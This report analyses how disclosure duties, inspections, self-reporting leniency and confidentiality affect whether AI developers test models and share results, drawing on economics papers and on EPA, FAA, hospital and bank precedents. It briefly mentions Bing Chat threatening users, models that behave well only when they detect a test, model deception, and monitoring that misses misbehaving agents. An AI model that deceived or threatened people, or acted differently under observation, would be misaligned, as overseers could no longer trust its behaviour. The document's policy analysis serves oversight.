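Developers usually know something about a system's safety before they test it. The main example in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) is a homeowner who suspects that water is collecting under her house and could hire a surveyor to find out. If she must show buyers the survey, she may prefer not to commission one, so that buyers can't tell her apart from owners with less reason to worry.

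In the AI example, suppose half of developers have reason to think their model is safe with probability 0.7, and the other half with probability 0.3. The regulator can't see these suspicions. Under a perfectly enforced duty to disclose, the confident developers test, because they expect to get 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, more than the 0.5 they would get if nobody tested. The regulator then knows that developers who report nothing are the worried ones, and gives their models a 0.3 probability of being safe. The worried developers don't test, because testing would get them 0.25 on average, less than the 0.3 they get by reporting nothing. Half of all developers now report results, but these are the developers with less need for a test.

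Bar-Gill and Porat point out that disclosure is no longer voluntary if a buyer may ask "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. The European Commission can ask a developer that question through a request under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, so a developer deciding whether to run a test has to consider that the Commission may later ask for the result.

One proposed compromise is a duty to disclose only after the sale, which encourages more investigation than a duty to disclose before it. A rough equivalent for AI would be a rule that developers hand over certain results some months after a model's release. This would preserve more of the incentive to test than disclosure before release, but the regulator would learn of a danger only after the public was exposed to it.

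### Hidden and visible testing

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, conclude that a regulator is better off not seeing which tests a developer runs. In their model, a sender (here, the developer) chooses how much to find out about some quantity between 0 and 1, and finer information costs more. The sender then decides whether to pay a fee to have its finding certified. The receiver (the regulator) tries to estimate the quantity, while the sender wants the estimate to be as high as possible.

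If the receiver can see what the sender investigated, the sender never investigates. Honest evidence can't raise the receiver's estimate on average, since the good news and the bad news balance out, so the sender would spend resources for no expected gain. When the receiver can see that nobody looked, it has no grounds for suspicion and keeps its original estimate. If the investigation is hidden, the sender can't credibly promise not to look, because it is tempted to investigate secretly and certify only a good result. The receiver learns something because of this temptation. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the receiver is never worse off when investigation is hidden, and is better off whenever the sender then finds anything out.

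This reverses one of the more promising results about inspectors. When three quarters of developers already had evidence, inspectors who could establish which developers had it got all of those developers to volunteer it. In the example with a test costing 0.05, the same inspectors would clear an untested developer of suspicion. A developer would get 0.5 by not testing and 0.45 by testing, so nobody would test. A register of every test a developer has run therefore helps a regulator if the developer would run those tests anyway, but it may do harm if the developer can choose not to run them.

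An access power could discourage testing even when inspectors ask for no results. Polinsky and Shavell note that firms without information would like to prove that they have none, but assume that no private auditor could certify this. But the state can compel testimony and issue subpoenas, so a developer subject to these powers can more credibly claim that it has not run the tests.

Whitmeyer and Zhang's results on certification fees depend on the same point, because their sender can also have its ignorance certified. If certification is free, the sender investigates nothing and proves that it hasn't, but a fee can prevent this. Suppose an AI developer has to pay 0.2 to prove anything to the regulator. If it proves that it hasn't tested, it is left with 0.30. If it tests, it pays the fee only when the result is good, which leaves it with 0.35 on average, so it tests. In this example, any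 fee between 0.1 and 0.4 makes testing the only outcome. Disclosure costs are usually bad for the regulator, but here the fee helps by making it expensive for developers to prove their ignorance.

Hidden investigation also has a weakness, because developers learn only what they need. In the earlier example, disclosure costs 0.1 and developers above 0.2 disclose. If gathering evidence has a very small but nonzero cost, a developer in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model finds out only whether its AI's safety is above or below 0.2. The same 80% of developers disclose, but each proves only that it is above 0.2. The regulator's average squared error is 0.043, about 65 times what it was when developers knew and disclosed their exact safety, but counting disclosures would not reveal the difference.

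Whitmeyer and Zhang's model does not let senders hide part of an investigation that is supposed to be visible. They say that if senders could, visible investigation might sometimes be better than hidden investigation. Real developers can run informal tests that never reach an official register, so the case for leaving testing hidden is weaker in practice than in the model.

### When enforcement becomes too strict

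Few disclosure duties are perfectly enforced. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study a drug company that chooses how thoroughly to test its product and may hide a bad result, risking a fine if it is caught. They start from the case of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of the dangers before the withdrawal. In 2007 Congress required companies to post basic trial results within a year of completion, but the regulator seldom fined those that didn't, and campaigners called for stricter enforcement.

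Dahm and colleagues show that stricter enforcement leads companies to hide fewer results but also to test less. A higher fine makes bad results more costly for a company. More effective inspections make the public less likely to suspect that a company with no results to report is hiding something, which raises the reward for not testing at all. The best policy may therefore tolerate some hidden results. In some cases, better detection would make society worse off even if it cost nothing.

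The same trade-off appears in the AI example if only half of developers can afford tests. Developers that hide bad results can then pass as developers that can't test. Total information is again the share of developers whose model's safety the regulator knows exactly.

| Rule | Developers that test | Volunteered | Reported under a duty or found by the regulator | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
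| Disclosure is voluntary, no inspection | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Inspectors search files, success rate 2/3 | 50% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| Inspectors search files, success rate 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate 2/3, with a concealment penalty of 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfectly enforced duty to disclose | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Duty to test where affordable, and to disclose | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
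| Regulator tests every model itself, success rate 95% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% |

In the first row, every volunteered result is good, so the regulator identifies no unsafe models. A moderately effective file search corrects this without reducing testing. But testing can stop when inspectors succeed more than 80% of the time, and it always stops above about 89%, because a developer that hasn't tested does better than one that has.

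When developers' evidence was fixed, a concealment penalty of 0.25 made all of those with evidence volunteer it. If developers can instead choose whether to test, the same penalty, with equally skilled inspectors, stops everyone from testing.

A power to test the model itself avoids the problem because the regulator doesn't need the developer's results. In the last row, developers also stop testing, but only because the regulator does nearly all the testing for them. This requires a regulator that can test as well as a developer and pay for the tests itself, which is a lot to assume for the most advanced models.

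Testing collapses so completely in these cases partly because every developer in the example faces the same cost and gets only a better or worse estimate from a test. If developers varied more, testing would decline gradually.

### How the regulator treats an untested model

Whether developers test also depends heavily on how the regulator treats a model nobody has evidence about. Dahm and colleagues find that a company will test under effective monitoring only if a middling reputation is worth less to it than the average value of a very good and a very bad one, weighted by their probabilities. In the AI example the two are worth exactly the same, so even a small cost of testing is enough to deter the company.

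Suppose the regulator instead prohibits release without proof of safety. A developer that doesn't test gets 0, while one that tests gets 0.45 on average, even if it has to disclose every result, so requiring full disclosure doesn't deter testing. If the regulator allows release unless there is proof of danger, a developer that doesn't test gets 1. Testing could only lower that payoff, so the developer doesn't test under any disclosure rule.

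*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) similarly argues about AI that demanding strong evidence of harm before regulating can make that evidence harder to obtain, and that the first aim of regulation should be to produce it. The paper's example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on how its technical and organisational choices had led to them. If Microsoft had an explanation, it didn't share it, but the case doesn't show that the company avoided looking for one.

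### Requiring the test

Developers who have a duty to test cannot choose to stay ignorant. In the original example, where every developer can afford the test, each pays 0.05 and reports the result, so the regulator learns everything. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also require them to disclose their findings.

The difficulty is specifying the test. Suppose a developer could also meet the duty with a superficial test that costs 0.01 and that every model passes. If the regulator can't tell the two tests apart, it can't give much weight to a pass, and the developer has no reason to pay for the better one. Every developer then complies by running the superficial test and keeps 0.49, while the regulator's estimate stays at 0.5, as it would if none had tested.

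Even detailed testing rules leave gaps. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. Bicycles change slowly enough for officials to find and fill such gaps, but a fixed list of tests for AI models might be out of date within months.

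A regulator can also raise the standard for passing a test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to pick simple pass/fail ones. Raising the standard for certification can then give buyers better information and also reduce spending on tests. But someone has to know what a higher standard would be, and the science of testing is still at an early stage for some of the risks that worry AI regulators most, such as a model deceiving its developer.

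### Audits that inspectors agree not to read

Regulators can also let a company examine itself without making it hand over its reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has such a policy for companies' internal quality audits. The current guide, FDA (2007), replaced a 1996 version. According to Chapman, writing on the website of the company Redica, FDA inspectors don't review drug companies' internal audit reports during inspections, although companies must provide them in some circumstances. Inspectors can still ask for evidence that a company has a working audit programme run by suitable people.

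The protection covers the company's criticism of itself more than the facts behind that criticism. FDA's *Questions and Answers Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* explains that a drug maker may throw away the report of a routine audit once it has verified all the corrections, but must keep the records of what it corrected. If an audit finds a fault in a mixing step and the company changes the mixing time, inspectors can see the new procedure and the documents supporting the change.

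The FDA therefore gives up some information in return for audits that are presumably more candid. Its inspectors may never read a manager's harsh criticism of a production line, but they can see whether the company repaired it. This arrangement suits a regulator that mainly wants faults corrected, but is much less suitable for one that has to decide whether a product should be on the market, because the worst faults may be ones the company found and couldn't correct.

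For medical devices, the FDA has moved in the other direction. Its revised quality rule, which took effect on 2 February 2026, drops the old rule's exception for internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. *FDA inspections* (LeBlanc, 2024), a post on a forum for regulatory specialists, quotes the agency's summary of the comments it received, most of which asked it to keep the exception. Many companies valued the protection, but this doesn't show that it made their audits more honest. The change may provide a better test. If the protection mattered, device makers should now write fewer or blander audit reports than drug makers do. This would be hard to measure because inspectors don't routinely see drug makers' reports, which are still private.

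### Which AI tests a disclosure duty could discourage

AI developers run many tests for their own purposes. They need to know whether a new model writes better code than the last one, and customers expect to see the scores. In the example, a developer would run the test even under a strict duty to disclose if the result were worth more than 0.05 to its engineers. Disclosure rules are therefore unlikely to reduce standard tests of skill. They will probably not reduce tests of reliability or of resistance to common misuse either, because failures in those areas lose customers.

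Developers are also fairly likely to keep running tests that find repairable problems. Suppose a developer can make an unsafe model safe for 0.1. Testing then yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.90, far more than the 0.5 for not testing, even though the developer has to disclose the final result. The advantage shrinks if the regulator also penalizes the developer for the original failure, but a sensible regulator would have little reason to do so.

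Developers are most likely to drop tests that aren't needed to sell the product and that may reveal a problem nobody knows how to fix. Examples might include testing whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test, studying how months of conversation with a chatbot affect its users, and measuring how often the company's own monitoring misses a misbehaving agent. A developer could drop any of these without delaying a release, and outsiders might never know it had considered them. These tests may be more valuable to a safety regulator than the ones developers still run.

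California's SB 53 exempts developers from reporting deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The exemption keeps useful evidence from the state, but it also gives developers less reason to avoid such tests. If they would run the tests anyway, California loses information because of the exemption. If they would otherwise drop the tests, the state loses little, and the developers at least learn something they might act on.

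In California, a large developer's duty to test depends heavily on its published framework, because it must run the tests it promises there. But the developer writes the framework and can choose tests that its models are likely to pass. The required summaries of risk from internal use have the same weakness, because a developer can meet the requirement by summarizing a shallow assessment.

The EU's code of practice goes further by committing its signatories to testing by independent outsiders. A signatory usually can't avoid a bad result by not testing, and outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to choose an easy test. Their results are still limited by the time and access they get. The code also lets a developer decide how far its own staff investigate beyond the agreed risks, and the Commission can later request whatever they find.

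Article 92 partly offsets the incentive to avoid testing, since it lets the Commission have a model evaluated whether or not the developer has tested it. Of the EU's powers, this one gives developers the least reason to stay ignorant. If the Commission can find evaluators able to design the test, a developer that has avoided studying deception in its model can't be sure that the regulator will know equally little.

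## What happens to those who report their own problems

A developer that finds a fault in testing must decide whether to tell the regulator. If the fault breaks a rule, the developer must also consider the fine. A regulator can encourage reporting by fining firms less for faults they report than for faults that inspectors discover.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement. In the model, a firm reports a fault if the penalty for reporting is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the full penalty is €15 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the firm reports only if the penalty for reporting is at most €1.5 million. If more inspectors raise the chance to 20%, that limit doubles to €3 million.

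Suppose the regulator charges €2 million for a reported fault. When inspectors find 10% of faults, no firm reports, and the regulator learns only of the faults its inspectors find. When they find 20%, every firm reports, and the regulator learns of every fault that firms know about. More inspection leads to more reporting here because a firm pays more for a fault that inspectors find than for one it reports. This difference works like the concealment penalty in the file search.

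Kaplow and Shavell point out two advantages of self-reporting. The regulator saves the cost of detecting the faults that firms report, and firms face a known sanction instead of risking a larger one. Deterrence need not suffer, because the regulator can set the sanction for reporting just below what a silent firm would pay on average. But under a complete amnesty, a firm can always escape punishment by reporting, so it has less reason to prevent the fault.

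### Why a lower fine may not be enough

A firm that admits a fault may also lose customers or face lawsuits. Suppose this outside loss is *L*, and the firm suffers it whenever the fault becomes known. If the chance of detection is *p*, the full fine is *F* and the sanction for reporting is *r*, the firm reports when

*r* + *L* ≤ *p*(*F* + *L*), or *r* ≤ *pF* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of being caught and would then be fined €15 million. With no outside loss, it has reason to report its own problem only if the sanction for reporting is below €1.5 million. An outside loss of €1 million lowers that limit to €0.6 million. If the outside loss is above about €1.7 million, the firm stays silent even when the regulator waives the whole fine.

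The table assumes a complete amnesty of this kind, with firms' outside losses spread evenly between zero and €4 million. "Total information" is the share of known faults that reach the regulator.

| Chance of detection | Largest outside loss at which a firm reports | Firms that report | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.8 million | 20% | 24% |
| 10% | €1.7 million | 42% | 48% |
| 20% | €3.75 million | 94% | 95% |

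The silent firms are those with the most to lose from publicity. They probably have the most serious faults, since those attract the most lawsuits and the worst headlines. If the regulator keeps reports secret, a firm that reports avoids the losses from publicity, so every firm in the example reports, but the public learns nothing.

Firms also have to believe the regulator's promise of leniency, because officials could accept a report and then impose the full fine anyway. If the fine is the only loss at stake, a complete amnesty is attractive only if a firm thinks this is less likely than being caught without reporting. A regulator that inspects rarely therefore needs to be especially trustworthy, although firms have had few chances to see how it behaves.

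### The American offer to polluters

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower fines for self-reported violations since 1995. Its fines have a "gravity" part, which punishes the firm, and an "economic benefit" part, which recovers what the firm gained by not complying.

Under its 2000 audit policy, EPA waives the entire gravity-based part of the penalty for a firm that finds a violation through systematic audits. The firm must disclose the violation within 21 days, correct it within 60 days, take steps to prevent a repeat and cooperate with the agency. If the firm found the violation some other way, EPA waives 75%. Repeated violations don't qualify, and neither do those that caused or may cause serious harm. EPA also doesn't recommend criminal prosecution or routinely request firms' audit reports. But the policy is only a guideline for officials,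 so firms have no enforceable right to the reduction.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) works out what these terms mean for a firm that considers only the fine. Whatever the size of the fine, a firm with systematic audits gains by reporting if the gravity part's share of the whole fine is larger than the chance of escaping detection.

One example is GTE, a telephone company that had failed to notify authorities of batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. EPA charged it $52,264 for the economic benefit and waived the gravity part of the penalty, which was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance of detection is above about 2%. For a factory that has saved a lot of money by not replacing its pollution controls, the gravity part might be only 50% of the total, so reporting would be worthwhile only if detection was more likely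 than not. With the smaller 75% reduction, GTE would have gained by reporting only if the chance of detection was above about 27%.

EPA's Audit Policy therefore appeals most to firms with paperwork violations, which save them little money. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with violations that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17% of those EPA found. Before any reduction, the average fine per violation was $5,674 in the Audit Policy cases, compared with $17,800 in EPA's other administrative cases and $527,236 in civil court cases.

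By those percentages, firms volunteered roughly 290 violations of other kinds, including actual emissions, in six years, while EPA's ordinary enforcement found well over 10,000. The lower fines suggest that most of the missing reports were not serious, though a missing report can be, for instance if firefighters don't know what a building contains.

Pfaff and Sanchirico can't tell why the volunteered violations were so minor. They suggest that some firms may have reported trivial faults to distract EPA from worse ones. Firms may also have feared private lawsuits, since a plaintiff can more easily claim damages for an illegal discharge than for a late form. Or they may have found serious violations and corrected them without telling anyone. That could satisfy an agency that only wants less pollution, but not one that needs to warn other firms about a hazard.

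### Whether inspections prompt reports

Most of the American evidence supports Kaplow and Shavell's prediction that more enforcement brings more reports. Using a large data set on the Audit Policy, Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures. Immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed also made disclosure more likely. Stafford (2006), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, likewise found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more than those unlikely to be inspected.

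*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (Stretesky, 2006), by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not. But every company in the comparison group had been caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. Regulators catch many violators by inspecting them, so the sample probably contained an unusually large number of inspected companies, which would hide some of the effect. The study also found that large companies were more likely to use the policy.

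None of these comparisons is an experiment. Inspectors choose which firms to visit, and a visit may reveal a problem that the firm then has little choice but to discuss. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013) avoids part of this difficulty by using a small field trial in which Norway's environmental regulator assigned firms to different treatments at random, according to Telle's 2012 discussion paper on the same trial. Inspectors found more violations in on-site audits than firms admitted in self-audits. Because the assignment was random, this points to firms under-reporting rather than to inspectors having visited worse firms.

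The Norwegian regulator also told some firms that it would audit more often. The trial found that this announcement had no effect on compliance, while an actual audit raised later compliance substantially. But the trial was small, so it may have missed an effect, and the firms may not have believed the announcement. Jodi Short, who co-wrote *Coerced Confessions*, describes a similar pattern among hundreds of American factories in *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review. She found that firms were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them than when regulators only warned them.

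Telle's results are about compliance and reporting in response to a request, so they don't directly show what firms would volunteer. But they suggest that an access power has little effect unless regulators use it. The threat of penalties also has to be credible. In an earlier paper about Norway, *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) found that minor violations were common because the authorities enforced those rules laxly. Serious violations were rarer, and firms faced a credible threat of punishment for them.

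### How regulators treat those who report

A self-reported violation also affects how the regulator views a firm afterwards, though EPA staff have disagreed about how. One inspector told Toffel and Short (*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, 2008) that she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a red flag.

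In practice, the agency was more generous. Toffel and Short studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using inspection records from 1991 to 2003. They measured environmental performance by accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from leaking or ruptured tanks. After facilities reported their own violations, they had fewer of these releases and regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but they found no evidence of either among facilities with poor records.

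Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that companies that reported their own problems improved their compliance and environmental performance, and so deserved the lighter scrutiny. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that reporting caused the improvement, because a company may start reporting at the same time as it hires better managers. Some evidence also shows no such improvement. Among 178 American chemical plants, toxic emissions followed similar trends whether or not a plant had used the self-reporting policy.

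Stafford found that self-reporting also reduced later inspections, but that facilities with good records may have gained less than those with poor records. That pattern is more worrying, because a firm with something to hide could then reduce its inspections by reporting a trivial fault. The two findings may differ because Stafford studied hazardous waste and Toffel and Short studied air pollution. Either way, a regulator has reason to keep inspecting firms that report, at least occasionally, because even a wholly true report can reduce the total information available if it guarantees fewer inspections.

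Several American states have gone further than the EPA. Some keep audit documents out of court, while others also give firms immunity from penalties for violations they disclose. A comparison of these laws suggests protecting the documents tends to reduce pollution, but sweeping immunity increases it. This fits the theory, since full immunity removes much of a firm's reason to prevent violations.

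### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they were cleared to fly. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

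The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme for near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the agency that would read their reports could also suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, to run the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976.

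NASA's analysts read each report, contact the pilot if they need more detail, and then remove the identifying information. They send out safety alerts and keep a public database. The FAA's rules bar it from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

A pilot who reports also gets limited protection if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA can still record the violation but doesn't impose a fine or suspend the licence. To qualify, the pilot must have broken the rule inadvertently, had no violation in the previous five years and filed within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or violations that show a lack of competence.

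The protection pilots get by reporting their mistakes to NASA is useful only if the FAA might find out anyway. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, so filing a report is an easy precaution. The FAA's own monitoring therefore encourages pilots to report to NASA. Pilots have less reason to report a mistake that nobody else could have noticed, but many do so anyway, perhaps because they want to warn others and trust NASA to keep their names secret.

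By the late 2010s NASA was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year. That volume shows that people use the reporting system, but not how much it improves safety. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme to measure the system's effectiveness. The number of reports isn't an accident statistic either, because a rise may mean that pilots are making more mistakes or just that they are more willing to admit them.

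The FAA later added programmes that give it a more direct role in reviewing reports. In the Aviation Safety Action Program, which grew out of a trial at American Airlines in the 1990s, employees report to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA imposes no penalty, and the committee may recommend retraining or a change in procedure. The programme excludes crimes, deliberate disregard for safety and drug or alcohol use.

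*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), a review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that poor guidance had allowed inconsistent use and possible abuse of this programme, and that the FAA had no way to compile all the reports and look for national trends. Much of the information stayed with individual airlines, so counting these reports as information that reached the regulator would exaggerate what the FAA knew.

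Pilots' reporting programmes also lapsed at American, Delta and Comair in the late 2000s, when managers and unions disagreed over whether airlines could discipline pilots for what they reported. The FAA had not withdrawn its leniency, but that did little for pilots who feared their employer more than the regulator. There seems to be no good estimate of how many hazards went unreported during those gaps. AI developers' employees could face the same problem, because a safe harbour for the company doesn't help an engineer whose manager would prefer not to know about problems.

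### Southwest's overdue inspections

The FAA has a separate programme for violations by airlines themselves. An airline that discloses a violation, stops it at once and agrees on a lasting correction can avoid a civil penalty. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to disclose that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 of its Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights while the inspections were overdue.

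Southwest itself reported this serious fault to the FAA. But it kept flying the planes for several more days, on about 1,450 flights, and an FAA supervisor let it. Southwest later found cracks in six of the planes. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. In March 2008, a month before a House committee held a hearing on the case, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine. Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year.

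The case shows that a leniency programme can attract serious disclosures and still fail if officials don't act on them. Fining Southwest was reasonable because the airline had not met the condition of stopping the violation, but the fine might have led other airlines to conclude that disclosure was risky. A regulator can make that less likely by stating its conditions for leniency precisely in advance.

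### Denmark's change in the law

The Danish case is closer to a before-and-after test. Danish air traffic controllers used to report few of their own mistakes, because they could be punished for them and journalists could obtain the reports. A law passed in 2001 made reporting compulsory and penalised failure to report. It also gave immunity from penalties to anyone who reported within 72 hours, and made it an offence for officials to reveal the reports. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage, or drug or alcohol use.

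Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). Twenty arrived on the first day. There was no comparison group, but such a sudden jump is hard to explain any other way. Many of the new reports must have been about minor events, since the danger can't have risen as much as the number of reports did.

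The law changed several things at once, so the figures can't show whether immunity, secrecy or the duty to report mattered most. They do show that a duty to report needn't deter people from reporting if it comes with protection. As this report defines the terms, the 980 reports were compelled and the number volunteered probably fell, but the total amount of information rose greatly.

### What hospital leaders expected

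Denmark took a similar approach in hospitals in 2004, requiring staff to report errors and banning the use of those reports to punish them. Staff filed nearly 6,000 reports in the first year, but Denmark had no earlier national system to compare this with.

Many American states also require hospitals to report serious errors, and some publish the results. In *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems*, Weissman and colleagues (2005) asked hospital executives what they thought of such rules. Leaders of 203 of the 320 hospitals approached replied. Of the six states covered, two required reporting and disclosed the reports publicly, two required reporting but kept it confidential, and two had no mandatory system.

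Of these leaders, 69% thought that a compulsory, non-confidential system would discourage staff from reporting incidents inside the hospital, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. Crowding out internal reports would be especially harmful because a hospital can't tell the state about an error that its nurses have kept from their managers. Volunteered evidence and compelled reports could both fall.

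But the survey measured what leaders expected, not what staff did, and the leaders had an interest in opposing public disclosure. In the states that already published reports, 22% of leaders were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. This is probably because disclosure had turned out less harmful than they feared, though the states that adopted it may already have had more willing hospitals.

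Weissman and colleagues also described hypothetical incidents to the leaders. More than 90% said their hospital would report to the state an incident involving serious injury, but far fewer said it would report one involving moderate or minor injury. This pattern is the opposite of the one in the EPA data, and it is reassuring if the answers are accurate.

In two reports from 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services checked patient records for harm to hospital patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and compared it with what hospitals had recorded. Staff had reported only about 14% of the harmful events to their own hospital's system. State systems had received about 1%, partly because only about 12% of the events met the states' reporting requirements. Many of the events were temporary harms that staff may not have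 recognised as reportable. Still, staff didn't report most of the harm even to a confidential internal system that no regulator read, so fear of public disclosure can't be the main reason for their silence.

### Keeping volunteered evidence out of the newspapers

Reports have to stay confidential even when the press and campaigners request them. In the United States anyone can ask a federal agency for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may withhold confidential commercial information. For almost three decades, information that a company volunteered had stronger protection than information it was forced to hand over.

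The distinction came from *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1992 federal appeals court decision. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to study one another's mishaps. The institute gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the agency not publish them. Critical Mass, a campaign group, asked for copies.

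Under a 1974 ruling, an agency could withhold commercial information only if releasing it was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In *Critical Mass*, the judges kept that test for information companies were compelled to provide. They let agencies withhold volunteered information if the company would not normally make it public, an easier test that the nuclear reports met.

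A company in this position benefits from volunteering a document before the agency demands it. A volunteered document can be kept confidential as long as the company normally keeps such things private, but after a binding demand the company may have to prove that disclosure would cause competitive harm. The access power therefore encourages volunteering even if the agency never uses it, provided companies think a demand is likely. A submission counted as voluntary if the agency had not actually exercised its power. In 2001 the same court treated car makers' answers to federal questions about airbags as voluntary because the regulator had not followed the steps that would have made its request enforceable.

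The Supreme Court removed most of this difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received from the federal food-stamp programme. The court ruled that commercial information can count as confidential without proof that disclosing it would cause substantial competitive harm. It is enough that the owner normally and actually keeps the information private, at least when the government has promised to do the same.

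The ruling gave compelled information roughly the protection that volunteered information already had. Volunteering information became no riskier, but it no longer had a legal advantage over waiting for a demand. It is hard to tell whether the ruling changed companies' behaviour, since outsiders rarely see what companies volunteer in private. For AI developers, the federal rules matter mainly in dealings with CAISI. California's SB 53 separately exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public records law.

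### When bank examiners publish what they find

Bank supervisors have some of the strongest access powers of any regulator, but they still have to choose between publishing their findings and keeping them secret. American examiners can read a bank's files and question its staff, and they give the bank a rating that it must keep secret, though investors would like to know it. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, warns that publishing supervisors' findings could make banks less forthcoming, which would leave supervisors with worse information to publish.

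Suppose a bank knows that some of its loans are weak. If it tells the examiner, it has to take precautions that cost $2 million. If it hides the problem, the examiner finds it 40% of the time, and the bank then pays $10 million. Hiding the problem therefore costs $4 million on average, twice as much as reporting it, so the bank reports it.

Now suppose the supervisor publishes every problem it learns about, and each publication costs the bank $5 million in lost deposits and investment. Reporting a problem now costs the bank $7 million, while concealing it means a 40% chance of losing $15 million, or $6 million on average, so the bank conceals it. The supervisor now learns of 40% of such problems instead of all of them, and the public learns of 40% instead of none. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the supervisor or the public can do more with the information.

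The supervisor could make the bank candid again by raising the penalty for concealment, in this example from $10 million to at least $12.5 million. A better examiner could do the same by raising the chance of discovery above about 47%.

Evidence on this is indirect. A 1989 law made American bank regulators publish their enforcement orders, which had been private. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that regulators then issued more orders, used more standard wording in them, intervened sooner and relied more on signals that the public could also see. Regulators might have relied more on public signals because banks had become less candid, or because regulators wanted to be able to defend their decisions in public. Since regulators intervened sooner after the change, secrecy may have been protecting regulators who were slow to act as well as banks that were honest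 about their problems.

### Whether grave faults come in

EPA's policy mostly brought in paperwork violations, and the Danish law must have brought in many minor errors. This is partly because these schemes exclude the worst cases. EPA doesn't reduce fines for violations that caused serious harm, and the aviation schemes don't protect people who report accidents. These exclusions make sense when the regulator would learn of the event anyway, as with a plane crash, but less sense when only the firm knows about a serious danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. EPA's exclusion also covers violations that may cause serious harm, so it denies leniency to some of the firms whose reports would be most useful.

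One safe harbour regularly leads companies to report very serious offences. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has promised full immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that reports it before an investigation has begun. Applications rose from about one a year under an older, less certain promise to more than one a month. Waiving a fine doesn't reduce the private damages a company owes, but in 2004 Congress also cut those damages for cooperating companies, from three times their customers' losses to the losses they themselves had caused.

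Cartels are unusual because every member knows about the offence and only the first to report it gets full immunity. Each member has to consider that another may report first, which makes detection much more likely than it would be with inspectors alone. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that the number of cartels discovered rose when the new leniency policy began and later fell below its earlier level. He interprets the fall as a sign that companies were forming fewer cartels. If he is right, self-reports can fall because there are fewer offences to report.

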